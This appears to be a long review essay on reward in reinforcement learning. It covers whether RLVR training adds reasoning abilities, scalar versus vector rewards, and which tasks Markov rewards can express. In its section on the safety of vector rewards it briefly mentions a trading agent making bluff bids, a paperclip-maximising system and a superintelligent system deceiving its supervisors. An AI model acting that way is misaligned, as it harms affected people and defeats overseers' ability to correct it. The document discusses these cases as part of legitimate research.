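### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether training a model to maximise reward gives it new abilities or only makes it more likely to use methods it already had.

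Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to answer the question in their paper's title, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A problem that a model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts is probably beyond it.

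Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model is almost certain to solve the first, and its chance of solving the second is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. Its pass@256 is therefore over 99%, while the trained model's is 50%.

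Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% but steadily lowered pass@256.

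A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the correct answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one mathematics test, the original model gave valid reasoning for at least one correct answer to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass a full set of tests.

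They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original models, partly because the original models were quite likely to produce the same responses. However, they checked this on only two problems. Their comparison with distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, is more convincing. A distilled model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts they tested. This suggests that the small model could learn new methods, and that the reinforcement learning they studied hadn't taught it any.

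*AGPO* (2026) takes a similar view and suggests a mechanism. The probabilities of all possible responses have to add up to 1, so making known correct solutions more likely makes everything else less likely, including correct solutions the model has not yet tried.

There is also substantial evidence on the other side. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (May 2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and Liu, Diao and colleagues extended the approach in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). If they are right, the training that Yue and colleagues studied may have been too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the original. They also suggested that models might need to explore better, or to interact with an environment over many steps.

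Total pass@256 can also hide new abilities. If a model can solve 80 problems out of 100, and training adds 5 new ones but loses 10 old ones, the total falls to 75 despite the 5 gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found this pattern. A fair number of problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some on a test the model had not trained on, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Limiting the training updates to a particular set of hard problems raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests.

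This seems to me the most informative result in the dispute because it separates learning from forgetting. It means Yue and colleagues were right that training can narrow the range of problems a model solves, but a model whose range has narrowed may still have learned something new.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) still think that training only sharpens existing abilities. They tested a small model, with about a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems over the course of its training. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They argue that the model already had the knowledge, since it could solve nearly all the problems before training. But a test that easy leaves little room to reveal new abilities, and the small rise at 256 attempts is the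 opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

Bangera and Gupta also trained simple classifiers to detect, from the model's internal activity, whether a piece of reasoning contained a mistake they had planted. The classifiers did about equally well throughout training, so the model apparently did not develop a clearer internal representation of mistakes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found a different kind of internal change, in which 13 features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training had a clear one by the end.

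Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so for practical purposes it can't solve the problem, with less than a 1% chance of success even in 256 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem on about 36% of attempts, although it could already do each step before training.

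On this account, training with reward can enable a model to do much more than it could before, if it can already do the steps of a task some of the time. Language models learn those steps largely from human writing. The experiments in this dispute mostly used models far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so they don't settle how much a larger model could gain from longer training.

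## Can a single number stand for several goals at once?

DeepSeek wanted R1 to be helpful and safe as well as correct. A training method that compares responses by their reward needs one number for each response, so a developer with several aims has to combine them into a single score. Suppose a developer scores correctness and safety as 0 or 1 and adds the two scores. A correct but unsafe response and a safe but wrong one both get 1, so training treats them as equally good even if the developer prefers one.

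Silver and colleagues say their hypothesis allows for several goals because a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, and they want agents to receive a vector reward with a separate component for each objective.

"Scalar reward is not enough" accepts the 2021 hypothesis for learning, imitation and some language. It also accepts that an agent with a scalar reward could learn to cope with new situations, though not with new tasks. It argues that perception and social intelligence involve several objectives. For example, an animal that keeps looking around to identify a predator is less likely to make a mistake, but looking takes time and energy, and the best balance between accuracy and effort may change over time.

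An animal that has to divide its time between watching for predators and other activities faces a trade-off, but this doesn't show that it needs a vector reward. If its reward were survival time, missing a predator and wasting the day looking for one would both lower its return. The stronger objections concern goals that a single number can't represent properly.

### Weighted sums and the compromises they miss

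Suppose a robot can follow one of three policies to collect supplies for a stranded hiker. Policy A brings 10 days of food and no water, B brings 10 days of water and no food, and C brings 4 days of each. We can write the returns as (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

A weighted sum gives food a weight w between 0 and 1 and water the remaining weight, 1 − w. The scores are then:

- A: 10w
- B: 10(1 − w)
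- C: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

A scores at least 5 when w is at least a half, and B scores more than 5 when w is smaller, so no choice of weights makes C the best policy. But the hiker lasts only as long as the scarcer supply, which is 0 days under A or B and 4 days under C.

All three policies are on the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without making another worse. On a graph, C lies below the straight line from A to B, so the front bends inwards there. As Vamplew and colleagues note, no linear weighting favours a solution in such a concave region. If C had brought enough for 6 days, it would have been above the line and scored highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

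This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a designer can combine objectives in other ways. The designer could reward the robot for the number of days the hiker survives, which gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0 and 4, so a single number ranks C first.

Such a reward has to depend on what the robot has already collected. If it has four days' food and no water, another day's food adds nothing, but a day's water adds a day of survival. A Markov reward can reflect this only if the state includes the running totals of food and water. The designer also has to know in advance how the hiker's needs combine, which is easy in this example but may be very hard for objectives such as privacy and convenience.

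### Average returns and actual outcomes

Suppose the robot tosses a coin and follows A on heads and B on tails. On average it brings 5 days' food and 5 days' water. If we apply the hiker's rule, "take the smaller component", to these expected returns, the coin toss is worth 5 and beats C. But the hiker always ends up with either no food or no water, so if we apply the rule to each outcome and then average the results, the toss is worth 0.

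For a lone hiker, only the individual outcomes matter. But a camp that pools the deliveries of a thousand such robots would have about 5 days' supply of each for every hiker, so for the camp the coin toss is better than C. If we say that a user values the smaller component, we therefore also have to say whether that rule applies to average returns or to the return in each outcome.

The choice affects whether any scalar reward will work. If a reward gives A an expected return of a and B an expected return of b, the coin toss gets (a + b)/2, which can't be higher than both. Someone who judges by the smaller expected return prefers the toss to both A and B. No scalar reward can reproduce this preference, even one that depends on the whole history. The preference breaks the independence axiom, one of the conditions under which a goal can be written as a reward. If the rule applies to each outcome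 instead, a scalar reward can work, because the designer can wait until the end and give the robot the smaller total as its reward.

In the camp example, we could also treat all the robots as one agent and reward it for how long the pooled supplies last, which would again be a rule about outcomes. The problem is harder when a parent has one concert ticket and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the ticket to either child. The parent seems to care about each child's chance of going as well as about who goes.

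### Which goals survive the reduction to one number?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a scalar Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal with several objectives does only if that goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. The result assumes the same environment and discount factor for both.

This rules out many sensible goals, such as making the worst-performing objective as good as possible, satisfying as many minimum standards as possible, or maximising one objective once another has reached a certain level. There are exceptions when the extra objectives make no difference. If the robot always brought less water than food, for instance, a reward for water alone would be enough to maximise the smaller supply.

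The result resembles a 1955 theorem about groups by the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that expected utility could represent each person's preferences and the group's. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member gets the same expected utility from both. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate replace the people with objectives, though they need a new proof because a policy can usually produce infinitely many histories.

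To explain their result, they describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between a unit of one reward and a unit of another. If it wants to maximise the smaller total, its best choice may depend on what it already has, whereas every Markov reward has an optimal policy that ignores the past. This explanation fits goals about outcomes better than the goals in their theorem, which are about expected returns. An agent that only wants to balance its expected returns can toss a coin at every step without keeping count. But a weighted sum still doesn't express this goal, because with equal weights it gives the coin-tossing agent the same score as one that always takes the first reward.

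The theorem also depends on a strict test, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate use this test because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. If the aim is only to make one particular policy optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a Markov reward can always do it by giving 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. The stricter test is sensible for an engineer, but it matters less to the 2021 hypothesis, which is mostly about agents that maximise reward very well.

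A lexicographic goal, which puts objectives in strict order of priority, is even harder to express as one number. A car company might want the safest possible driving policy and use speed only to break ties. No weighted sum can express this, because under any weighting a gain in speed can outweigh a small enough loss of safety. Even if safety counts a million times as much as speed, the total rises when the policy gives up a millionth of a unit of safety for two extra units of speed.

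If safety and speed can both vary continuously, no single score can rank policies by safety first and use speed only to break ties. At each level of safety, a fast policy must score higher than a slow one, which leaves a gap between their scores. The gaps for different levels of safety can't overlap, because every policy at a safer level must outscore every policy at a less safe one. Each gap contains a fraction, so every level of safety would need its own fraction. But there are more levels of safety than fractions, so no such score exists.

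A single number can put safety ahead of speed when each has a limited number of levels. If safety is a whole number and speed runs from 0 to 99, then 100 × safety + speed ranks options by safety first and uses speed only to break ties. Once chance is involved, though, the probability of an accident can vary by any amount, and a single number can no longer preserve that ranking in every case.

Probably few people have goals like this. A passenger who put safety strictly first would refuse to arrive an hour earlier if that raised the risk of a crash by even one in a trillion. Most passengers probably give safety a very large weight instead, which a scalar reward can represent.

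### When priorities change

Suppose the robot has learned the value of each policy with equal weights on food and water, and has stored only the sums, which are 10 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C. Then the hiker finds a stream and needs only food. A is now the best policy and B is useless, but the robot can't tell them apart because both are stored as 10. If it had stored the food and water values separately, it could switch to A immediately.

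With vector rewards, an agent can act on its current priorities while it learns about objectives that may matter later. Vamplew and colleagues consider this a major advantage. They say that an agent that has observed only its current scalar reward has no basis for adapting if the reward changes significantly.

That claim is too strong, because an agent observes more than its reward. If the robot can see what it is carrying, it can learn which policy brings food and use this knowledge when its reward changes. Separate rewards make it easier to switch between objectives, but only those that somebody included beforehand. If the hiker unexpectedly needed medicine, for example, neither set of stored values would help.

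### Are vector rewards safer?

Vamplew and colleagues also think it would be dangerous to build a general intelligence that maximises a single reward. They compare the 2021 paper's pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity to make as many paperclips as it can. In their more ordinary example, a program that trades a household's solar power might submit bluff bids to lower the household's bills, even though the other households and the regulator would not accept this.

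A vector reward doesn't automatically prevent bluffing. If the designer forgot about honest bidding, the vector would omit it just as the single reward did. A designer who remembered it could add a penalty for bluffing to the single reward.

The better argument for vector rewards is that people can see the trade-offs and change them. Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent learn a set of policies for different trade-offs, so that a person or another overseer can review the results of one and switch to another without retraining the agent. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. If the controller has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it could detect that it lacks the right trade-off and ask a person, or shut down if nobody is available. A single reward would make it harder to identify the trade-off as the problem.

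They acknowledge that this would not guarantee control of a superintelligent system, which might deceive the people supervising it. Someone could fully accept the 2021 hypothesis that scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence and still prefer vector rewards because people can correct them more easily.

### Does the brain use a common currency?

Animals have many separate drives, including hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Some depend on several signals. The body monitors salt, for example, through taste receptors, signals from swallowing and digestion, and detectors of the blood's concentration. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that drives work on different time scales, since an animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or even days. They conclude that no single reward signal could combine all these drives.

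A single reward could represent goals that operate on different time scales. For example, it could fall sharply as soon as an animal is injured and slowly as the animal gets hungrier. The animal would then deal with the injury first and look for food later.

Evidence also suggests that the brain compares different rewards on one scale. In 2012, the neuroscientists Levy and Glimcher combined 13 brain imaging studies in which people valued things such as money, food and attractive faces. They found that activity in one region at the front of the brain rose and fell with the value people placed on all these rewards. They concluded that the region represents value in a "common currency" suitable for choosing between different kinds of reward.

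If the brain values different goods in a common currency, equally desirable goods should produce equal brain activity. For example, someone who is indifferent between a sum of money and a minute spent looking at an attractive face should show the same activity for both. According to *The root of all value* (2014), a blog post about Levy and Glimcher's paper, the two knew of only two studies that had tested this, and every experiment they reviewed included money. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, analysed a much larger set of 206 imaging studies and also found activity correlated with subjective value. But a correlation can't show that the brain uses this activity to choose.

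Vamplew and colleagues accept that there may be a common scale for comparing different goals, but object that the goals' relative weights keep changing, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. This isn't much of a problem for scalar reward, because the reward can depend on the animal's state. The same meal can give a reward of 5 when the animal is hungry and 1 when it is full.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject the common currency. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has the better research record, with an h-index (a measure based on citations) of 62 against 40, and the other has the better teaching rating, 7 out of 10 against 4. Walasek and Brown think we can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers, but not overall, because there is no general scale of academic quality. People would then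 have to rely on rankings and rules of thumb, which leads to the kind of inconsistent choices psychologists often observe.

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, argues that people with a common scale could make inconsistent choices too. Suppose one candidate has a good personality, another has a good work ethic, and people like them equally. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles the first takes many votes from the first and hardly any from the second. On the model Sripada favours, people's attention shifts between personality and work ethic as they add up the evidence. When they are thinking about personality, the two similar candidates split the wins that would have gone to the first. So we can't tell from inconsistent choices whether people use a common scale.

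Sripada's main positive argument for a common scale is that it is hard to see how people could manage so many trade-offs without one. With 20 kinds of goods, there are 190 pairs to compare, and a change in one good would affect 19 of them. A common scale needs only 20 values. He concedes that people often use shortcuts that don't involve an overall value, such as choosing the option that is clearly better on the most important feature. But he thinks they learn which shortcut to use from how well each has worked, and that this learning uses a common scale.

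This argument gives a good reason to expect common scales in brains, but it doesn't show that every choice uses one. The university can hire by discussing the candidates and voting, without anyone working out how many citations a point of teaching is worth.

### Where should the goals be combined?

An agent with one body can't go towards food and water at the same time if they are in opposite directions. It needs some way to decide which action comes first, however many goals it has. A scalar reward combines the goals before learning begins. Alternatively, an agent can learn about each goal separately and combine the results when it acts.

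Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues compared these two arrangements in a simulation in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022). Their agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5 and fell a little at every step. The agent had to raise all four levels to 5 and keep them there, learning as it went over 30,000 steps.

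One agent was a single neural network whose reward combined all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, each with a reward for one need. Both agents had the same number of adjustable weights, about 1.09 million. Each small network estimated how good every move would be for its need. The agent added the four estimates for each move and usually made the move with the highest total. For example, counting only the food and water networks, if the food network rated left 3 and right 1, while the water network rated left 0 and right 4, the totals would be 3 and 5, and the agent would go right.

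The modular agent needed much less random exploration. The single network did better when it spent longer making random moves at the start, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no such period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when the water network determines the move, it takes the agent to places the food network would not have, so the food network explores without any extra incentive.

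Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

Part of that failure may come from the formula for the combined reward rather than from having a single reward. The formula adds up the fourth powers of the four errors and takes the square root, so when one error is very large, correcting the others earns little reward. Correcting a level that is off by 1 earns a reward of 1 if the other three levels are right, but about 0.002 if one of them is stuck 15 too high. The modular agent did not have this problem because each module's reward depended only on its own level. A plain sum of the squared errors would also have avoided it, while still giving the single network one reward.

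A fuller study by the same team, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023), covered a variety of environments and again found that modular agents explored without extra incentives and coped better with change. They also kept meeting their needs well as the number of needs increased.

These are good reasons to keep goals separate during learning, at least in simulations of this kind. But the modular agent still adds its estimates into one number for each move. Since the sum gives every need equal weight, it also imposes an exchange rate between needs when the agent chooses a move. An agent could rank its moves without an exchange rate by putting its needs in a strict order of priority.

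The results are also compatible with the 2021 hypothesis. If separate drives help an agent survive, then maximising a single reward for survival might produce an agent that has them. Vamplew and colleagues grant that this is possible, and say evolution did something similar when selection for reproduction alone produced animals with many drives. But they argue that an artificial agent would have to rebuild its own internal structure to develop separate drives this way, and that it is more practical for designers to supply the separate objectives.

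## Which tasks can no Markov reward express?

Even a goal with a single objective can be impossible to express as a Markov reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found very simple tasks that no such reward can express in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Precup and Singh, who helped propose the reward-is-enough hypothesis, are among the paper's seven authors.

### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

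Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward he gets. Alice can tell Bob about the task only by choosing his reward. The task is therefore defined separately from the reward, which is only a way to express it.

We could define a task as a goal to reach, but this leaves a lot out. In a small grid with a flag in one square and a fire in another, "reach the flag as quickly as possible" doesn't tell us whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Abel and colleagues therefore use three richer definitions:

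- A set of acceptable policies divides all policies into those Alice accepts and those she doesn't.
- An ordering of policies ranks some policies above others. Alice can leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories ranks sequences of states and actions. For example, Alice might most like Bob to reach the flag safely within thirty steps, and otherwise to get halfway within twenty.

A reward realises an ordering of policies if their expected returns from the starting state follow the same order. It realises an ordering of trajectories if their returns follow Alice's ranking. For a set of acceptable policies, the strict test requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to be worse. A looser test lets the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

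Suppose a cleaning robot alternates daily between the kitchen and the hall, starting in the kitchen, and can either mop or sweep the room it is in. Its policy fixes one action for each room. Alice wants it to mop at least one room, so she gives it a reward of 1 each time it mops. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 10 for mopping both rooms, 5.26 for only the kitchen, 4.74 for only the hall, and 0 for neither. This reward passes the looser test, but no Markov reward passes the strict one, for the same reason that none can express the next task.

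### Mop one room and sweep the other

Alice now wants the robot to mop one room and sweep the other, and she doesn't mind which is which. Suppose some Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. The robot mops the kitchen under one policy and sweeps it under the other, so mopping and sweeping must be equally good there, and likewise in the hall. But then mopping both rooms or sweeping both earns just as much reward, so the two unacceptable policies are also optimal.

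Alice wants the right action in one room to depend on the action in the other, but a Markov reward cannot create that dependence. Changing the discount factor or the probabilities of moving between rooms doesn't help.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a DeepMind blog post also titled *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a more natural example. A robot has to go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If both routes are optimal, both directions are optimal in every square along the way, so the robot could move back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever and still get the highest return. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always go in the same direction".

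In an appendix, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. The set must contain every policy that chooses, whether at random or not, from a list of permitted actions for each state, and no other policies. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others then makes the set optimal. For the cleaning robot, the lists for both states would have to include both actions, which would also allow the policies Alice wanted to exclude.

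Their condition also rules out "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" as the only optimal policy. The return from an even mix is the average of the returns from the three moves, so if the mix is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

These failures matter less if Alice only wants acceptable behaviour. She can choose one of the two cleaning policies and reward the robot for following it. But she can't leave the choice to the robot, even though it might find one policy much easier to learn than the other.

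The 2021 paper's main theorem is that, for each of the three kinds of task, there are some pairs of environment and task for which no Markov reward works. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates this more strongly, claiming that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. Taken literally, this is false for the smallest environments. With one state and two actions, for instance, Alice can accept the first action, the second or both, and a Markov reward can express each of these choices.

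### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

If Alice knows exactly how a finite environment works, she can use an algorithm from Abel and colleagues to find a suitable reward or prove that none exists. For each policy, the algorithm first calculates how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later occasions. The robot's days in the kitchen count for 5.26 in total and its days in the hall for 4.74.

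Let a and b be the unknown rewards for mopping and sweeping the kitchen, and c and d those for mopping and sweeping the hall. The returns are:

- mop the kitchen, sweep the hall: 5.26a + 4.74d
- sweep the kitchen, mop the hall: 5.26b + 4.74c
- mop both: 5.26a + 4.74c
- sweep both: 5.26b + 4.74d

Each of Alice's requirements is now a linear equation or inequality, such as 5.26a + 4.74d > 5.26a + 4.74c. The algorithm uses linear programming, a standard way to solve many of these at once, to find a reward that makes the acceptable policies beat the others by the largest margin. If no positive margin is possible, no reward meets all her requirements.

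In this example, the first two returns add up to 5.26(a + b) + 4.74(c + d), and so do the last two. Two policies can't both beat two others if their total returns are equal. So the task fails the looser test as well as the strict one.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and 3 actions, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. But the algorithm only has to compare the acceptable policies with unacceptable ones that differ from them in a single state. If Alice accepts two policies, there are at most 80 of these.

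The shortcut works because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state at a time until it is optimal. If the acceptable policies beat all their unacceptable neighbours, the optimal policy must be acceptable. So if we start from an unacceptable policy and keep improving it, we must pass through one of those neighbours. The starting policy is no better than that neighbour, so it is also worse than every acceptable policy.

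The algorithm is efficient only if Alice can use any numbers as rewards. If she is limited to 0 and 1, for example, deciding whether a reward can express an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

The algorithm also has limited practical use because Alice needs to know which policies are acceptable and how the environment responds to every action. With that knowledge, she could usually program an acceptable policy directly. The algorithm is more useful for studying what rewards can express.

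Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that a vector reward can handle the cleaning task. Each time the robot mops, it gets 1 on the first component and −1 on the second. Sweeping earns 0 on both. Alice accepts a policy if its return is at least 2 on the first component and at least −8 on the second, so its discounted mopping must total between 2 and 8. Mopping one room gives 5.26 or 4.74, so both acceptable policies pass. Mopping both rooms gives 10 and mopping neither gives 0, so those policies fail.

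Miura proved that minimum returns of this kind can pick out any set of policies that always take the same action in the same state, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy lead to identical behaviour. Doing so may require as many components as there are unacceptable policies. But a robot that tosses a coin each day would pass with an expected mopping total of 5, although it often mops or sweeps both rooms. Minimum expected returns can't exclude this robot without also excluding an acceptable policy, because its expected returns are the averages of those for the two acceptable policies.

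### How common are inexpressible tasks?

To find out whether the cleaning task was a rare exception, Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on randomly generated sets of acceptable policies in small environments. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed from one another, testing 200 sets for each setting. Except when they varied the size, the environments had four states and three actions, which allows 81 policies.

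In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. More tasks passed the looser test than the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the number of acceptable policies rose, and fell most noticeably as those policies became more different from one another. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they used.

The cleaning example leads us to expect this effect of differences between policies. Suppose Alice accepts exactly two policies, which take different actions in three states that the agent visits under both. If both are optimal, the agent can take either policy's action in each of those states and still act optimally, so there are 2³ = 8 optimal policies, including six that Alice does not accept.

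The experiment shows that inexpressible sets are common among randomly chosen ones, but people don't choose tasks at random. Someone who accepts two ways of cleaning a room will often accept a mixture of them. So we can't infer from these results how often a real designer would choose a task that no Markov reward can express.

A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the algorithm had produced. It used the grid with the flag and the fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. Alice accepted two extremely cautious policies. Next to the fire, both steered in a safe direction and relied on a slip to carry the agent onwards. Over 50 runs, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, quickly learned one of these policies from the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

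This confirms that the designed reward works in practice, but the comparison doesn't show that it is better than the usual reward. The researchers scored the agents by how closely they matched the two cautious policies, which the usual reward was never meant to produce.

### One task in several environments

A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Suppose two buildings each have two rooms, and every room has a green and a red button. Alice wants Bob to press green in the first room and red in the second. In one building, green keeps Bob where he is and red moves him to the other room. In the other building, red keeps him where he is and green moves him.

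Suppose also that the reward can depend only on which room Bob is in. In the first building, following Alice's instructions takes Bob to the first room and keeps him there, so she should reward him for being in that room. In the second building, the same instructions keep him in the second room, so she should reward him for being there instead. Therefore, no single reward based on Bob's room can teach the task in both buildings.

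This example requires that the reward depend only on the room. If it could also depend on the button, Alice could give 1 for each correct press, which would work in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they don't prove it. Their algorithm can look for one reward that works across several environments if Alice knows them all in advance.

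For some tasks, the need to know the environment is hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate call the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state" a modal task, because it is about what the agent could do, not what it actually does. A robot that walks through a door that locks behind it breaks the instruction even if it never tries to go back.

Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary Markov reward can express any modal task in one given environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. For example, Alice can list the rooms in a known building from which there is no way back and penalise the robot for entering them, but the list is wrong if somebody fits a new lock. Skalse and Abate argue that making such lists defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in environments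 the designer doesn't fully understand.

The proof is very short because, by definition, a modal reward can depend on how the environment works and an ordinary reward can't. The result is still useful, because designers may well want modal tasks. For example, an agent trained in an imperfect simulation would probably be safer in the real world if it had learned to avoid both accidents and states from which one could easily happen.

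A single number at each step may be enough for modal tasks. Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm, which they haven't tested, in which the agent separately learns how well it could get back to the start from each state. The agent then multiplies its ordinary reward by a factor that is 0 when there is no way back and approaches 1 when return is easy. It maximises the resulting number, which depends partly on its own estimate of what it could do.

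### Tasks that involve risk

Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often explain this by assuming that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. For example, if the value of an amount is its square root, the guaranteed 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble only 0.5 × 3.32 = 1.66.

Alice might try to make Bob cautious by changing his reward so that his new return is always the square root of the old one. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can do this. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. This rules out square roots, logarithms and the other standard formulas for risk aversion.

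To see why, ignore discounting and suppose Bob earns 4 and then 5. The square root of his total rises from 0 to 2 and then to 3, so the reward for earning the 5 should be 1. If he had earned the 5 first, the reward for it should have been about 2.24. As with the hiker's supplies, the right reward depends on the running total, which the state may not include.

The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that could never happen in a particular environment. If each state can be reached in only one way, as in a branching tree, the current state determines the whole past, and Alice can choose a reward that makes Bob cautious. Skalse and Abate reply that she would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward wouldn't produce the same behaviour in other environments.

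### Does memory solve the problem?

The obvious reply to many of these examples is that the state was badly chosen, since a state should include whatever matters from the past. If the right reward depends on what the robot did yesterday, the state should include yesterday's action.

Alice can do this for the cleaning robot by adding its last action to the state and giving it a reward of 1 whenever it does something different from the day before. Since the robot changes rooms every day, it gets the highest return by always mopping one room and always sweeping the other, and either room can be the one it mops. This takes only four states instead of two. Similarly, the robot on the grid only needs to remember which way it was going.

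Bowling and colleagues give a general version of this solution. Suppose each history can be assigned a number for how good it is, and Alice judges uncertain prospects by the average of that number. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raises the number. In the square-root example, Bob would get 2 for the 4 and then 1 for the 5, which add up to 3, the square root of 9. Bowling and colleagues call this result trivial and point out that the reward may require memory of everything that has happened.

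A complete memory can make learning much harder. The cleaning robot has two choices a day, so after 30 days its work has more than a billion (2³⁰) possible records. It would almost never see the same record twice, so it could learn little from experience unless it knew which details to ignore. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason to study Markov rewards. Abel and Ho add that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which efficiently calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

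Alice can avoid most of this burden if she knows what needs to be remembered. She can use a reward machine, a small device that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and changes the reward accordingly, or linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually reach the flag". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that both can express a task like the cleaning one, in which two mixed policies rank equally and above two uniform ones. But unlike a Markov reward, a temporal logic condition is either true or false, so when neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, it can sort policies into only two groups and can't rank three of them one above another.

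The learner also needs the memory. If Alice keeps track of yesterday's action but the robot's state includes only the room, the same action will sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0 for no reason the robot can detect.

Memory solves the problem only when the missing information is about the past. It can't make an even mix of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy. If an agent were rewarded for playing each move equally often over a long match, one that cycled through them in a fixed order would earn just as much as one that chose at random. A record of the past is also not enough for the robot that must always be able to return, because the robot may never have tried the door.

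## Under what conditions can goals be written as reward?

Extra memory helps with only some of these goals. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. This result neither confirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis. It implies that anyone who accepts their definitions and thinks a goal can't be expressed this way should be able to name the axiom it breaks.

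### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are finite records of what an agent observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles between histories, since chance affects what happens. If Alice wants Bob to bring her coffee, she prefers histories in which he brings it, and she prefers a 90% chance of coffee to a 50% chance.

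These preferences don't depend on the environment, which only determines what histories are possible. Alice prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, she always prefers the histories it produces, so she can't prefer one of two policies that produce the same histories. This excludes any task in which she cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. The restriction is mild because Alice can still care about unlikely states. If there is any chance of a fire, for example, a security robot's response to it affects the gamble over histories.

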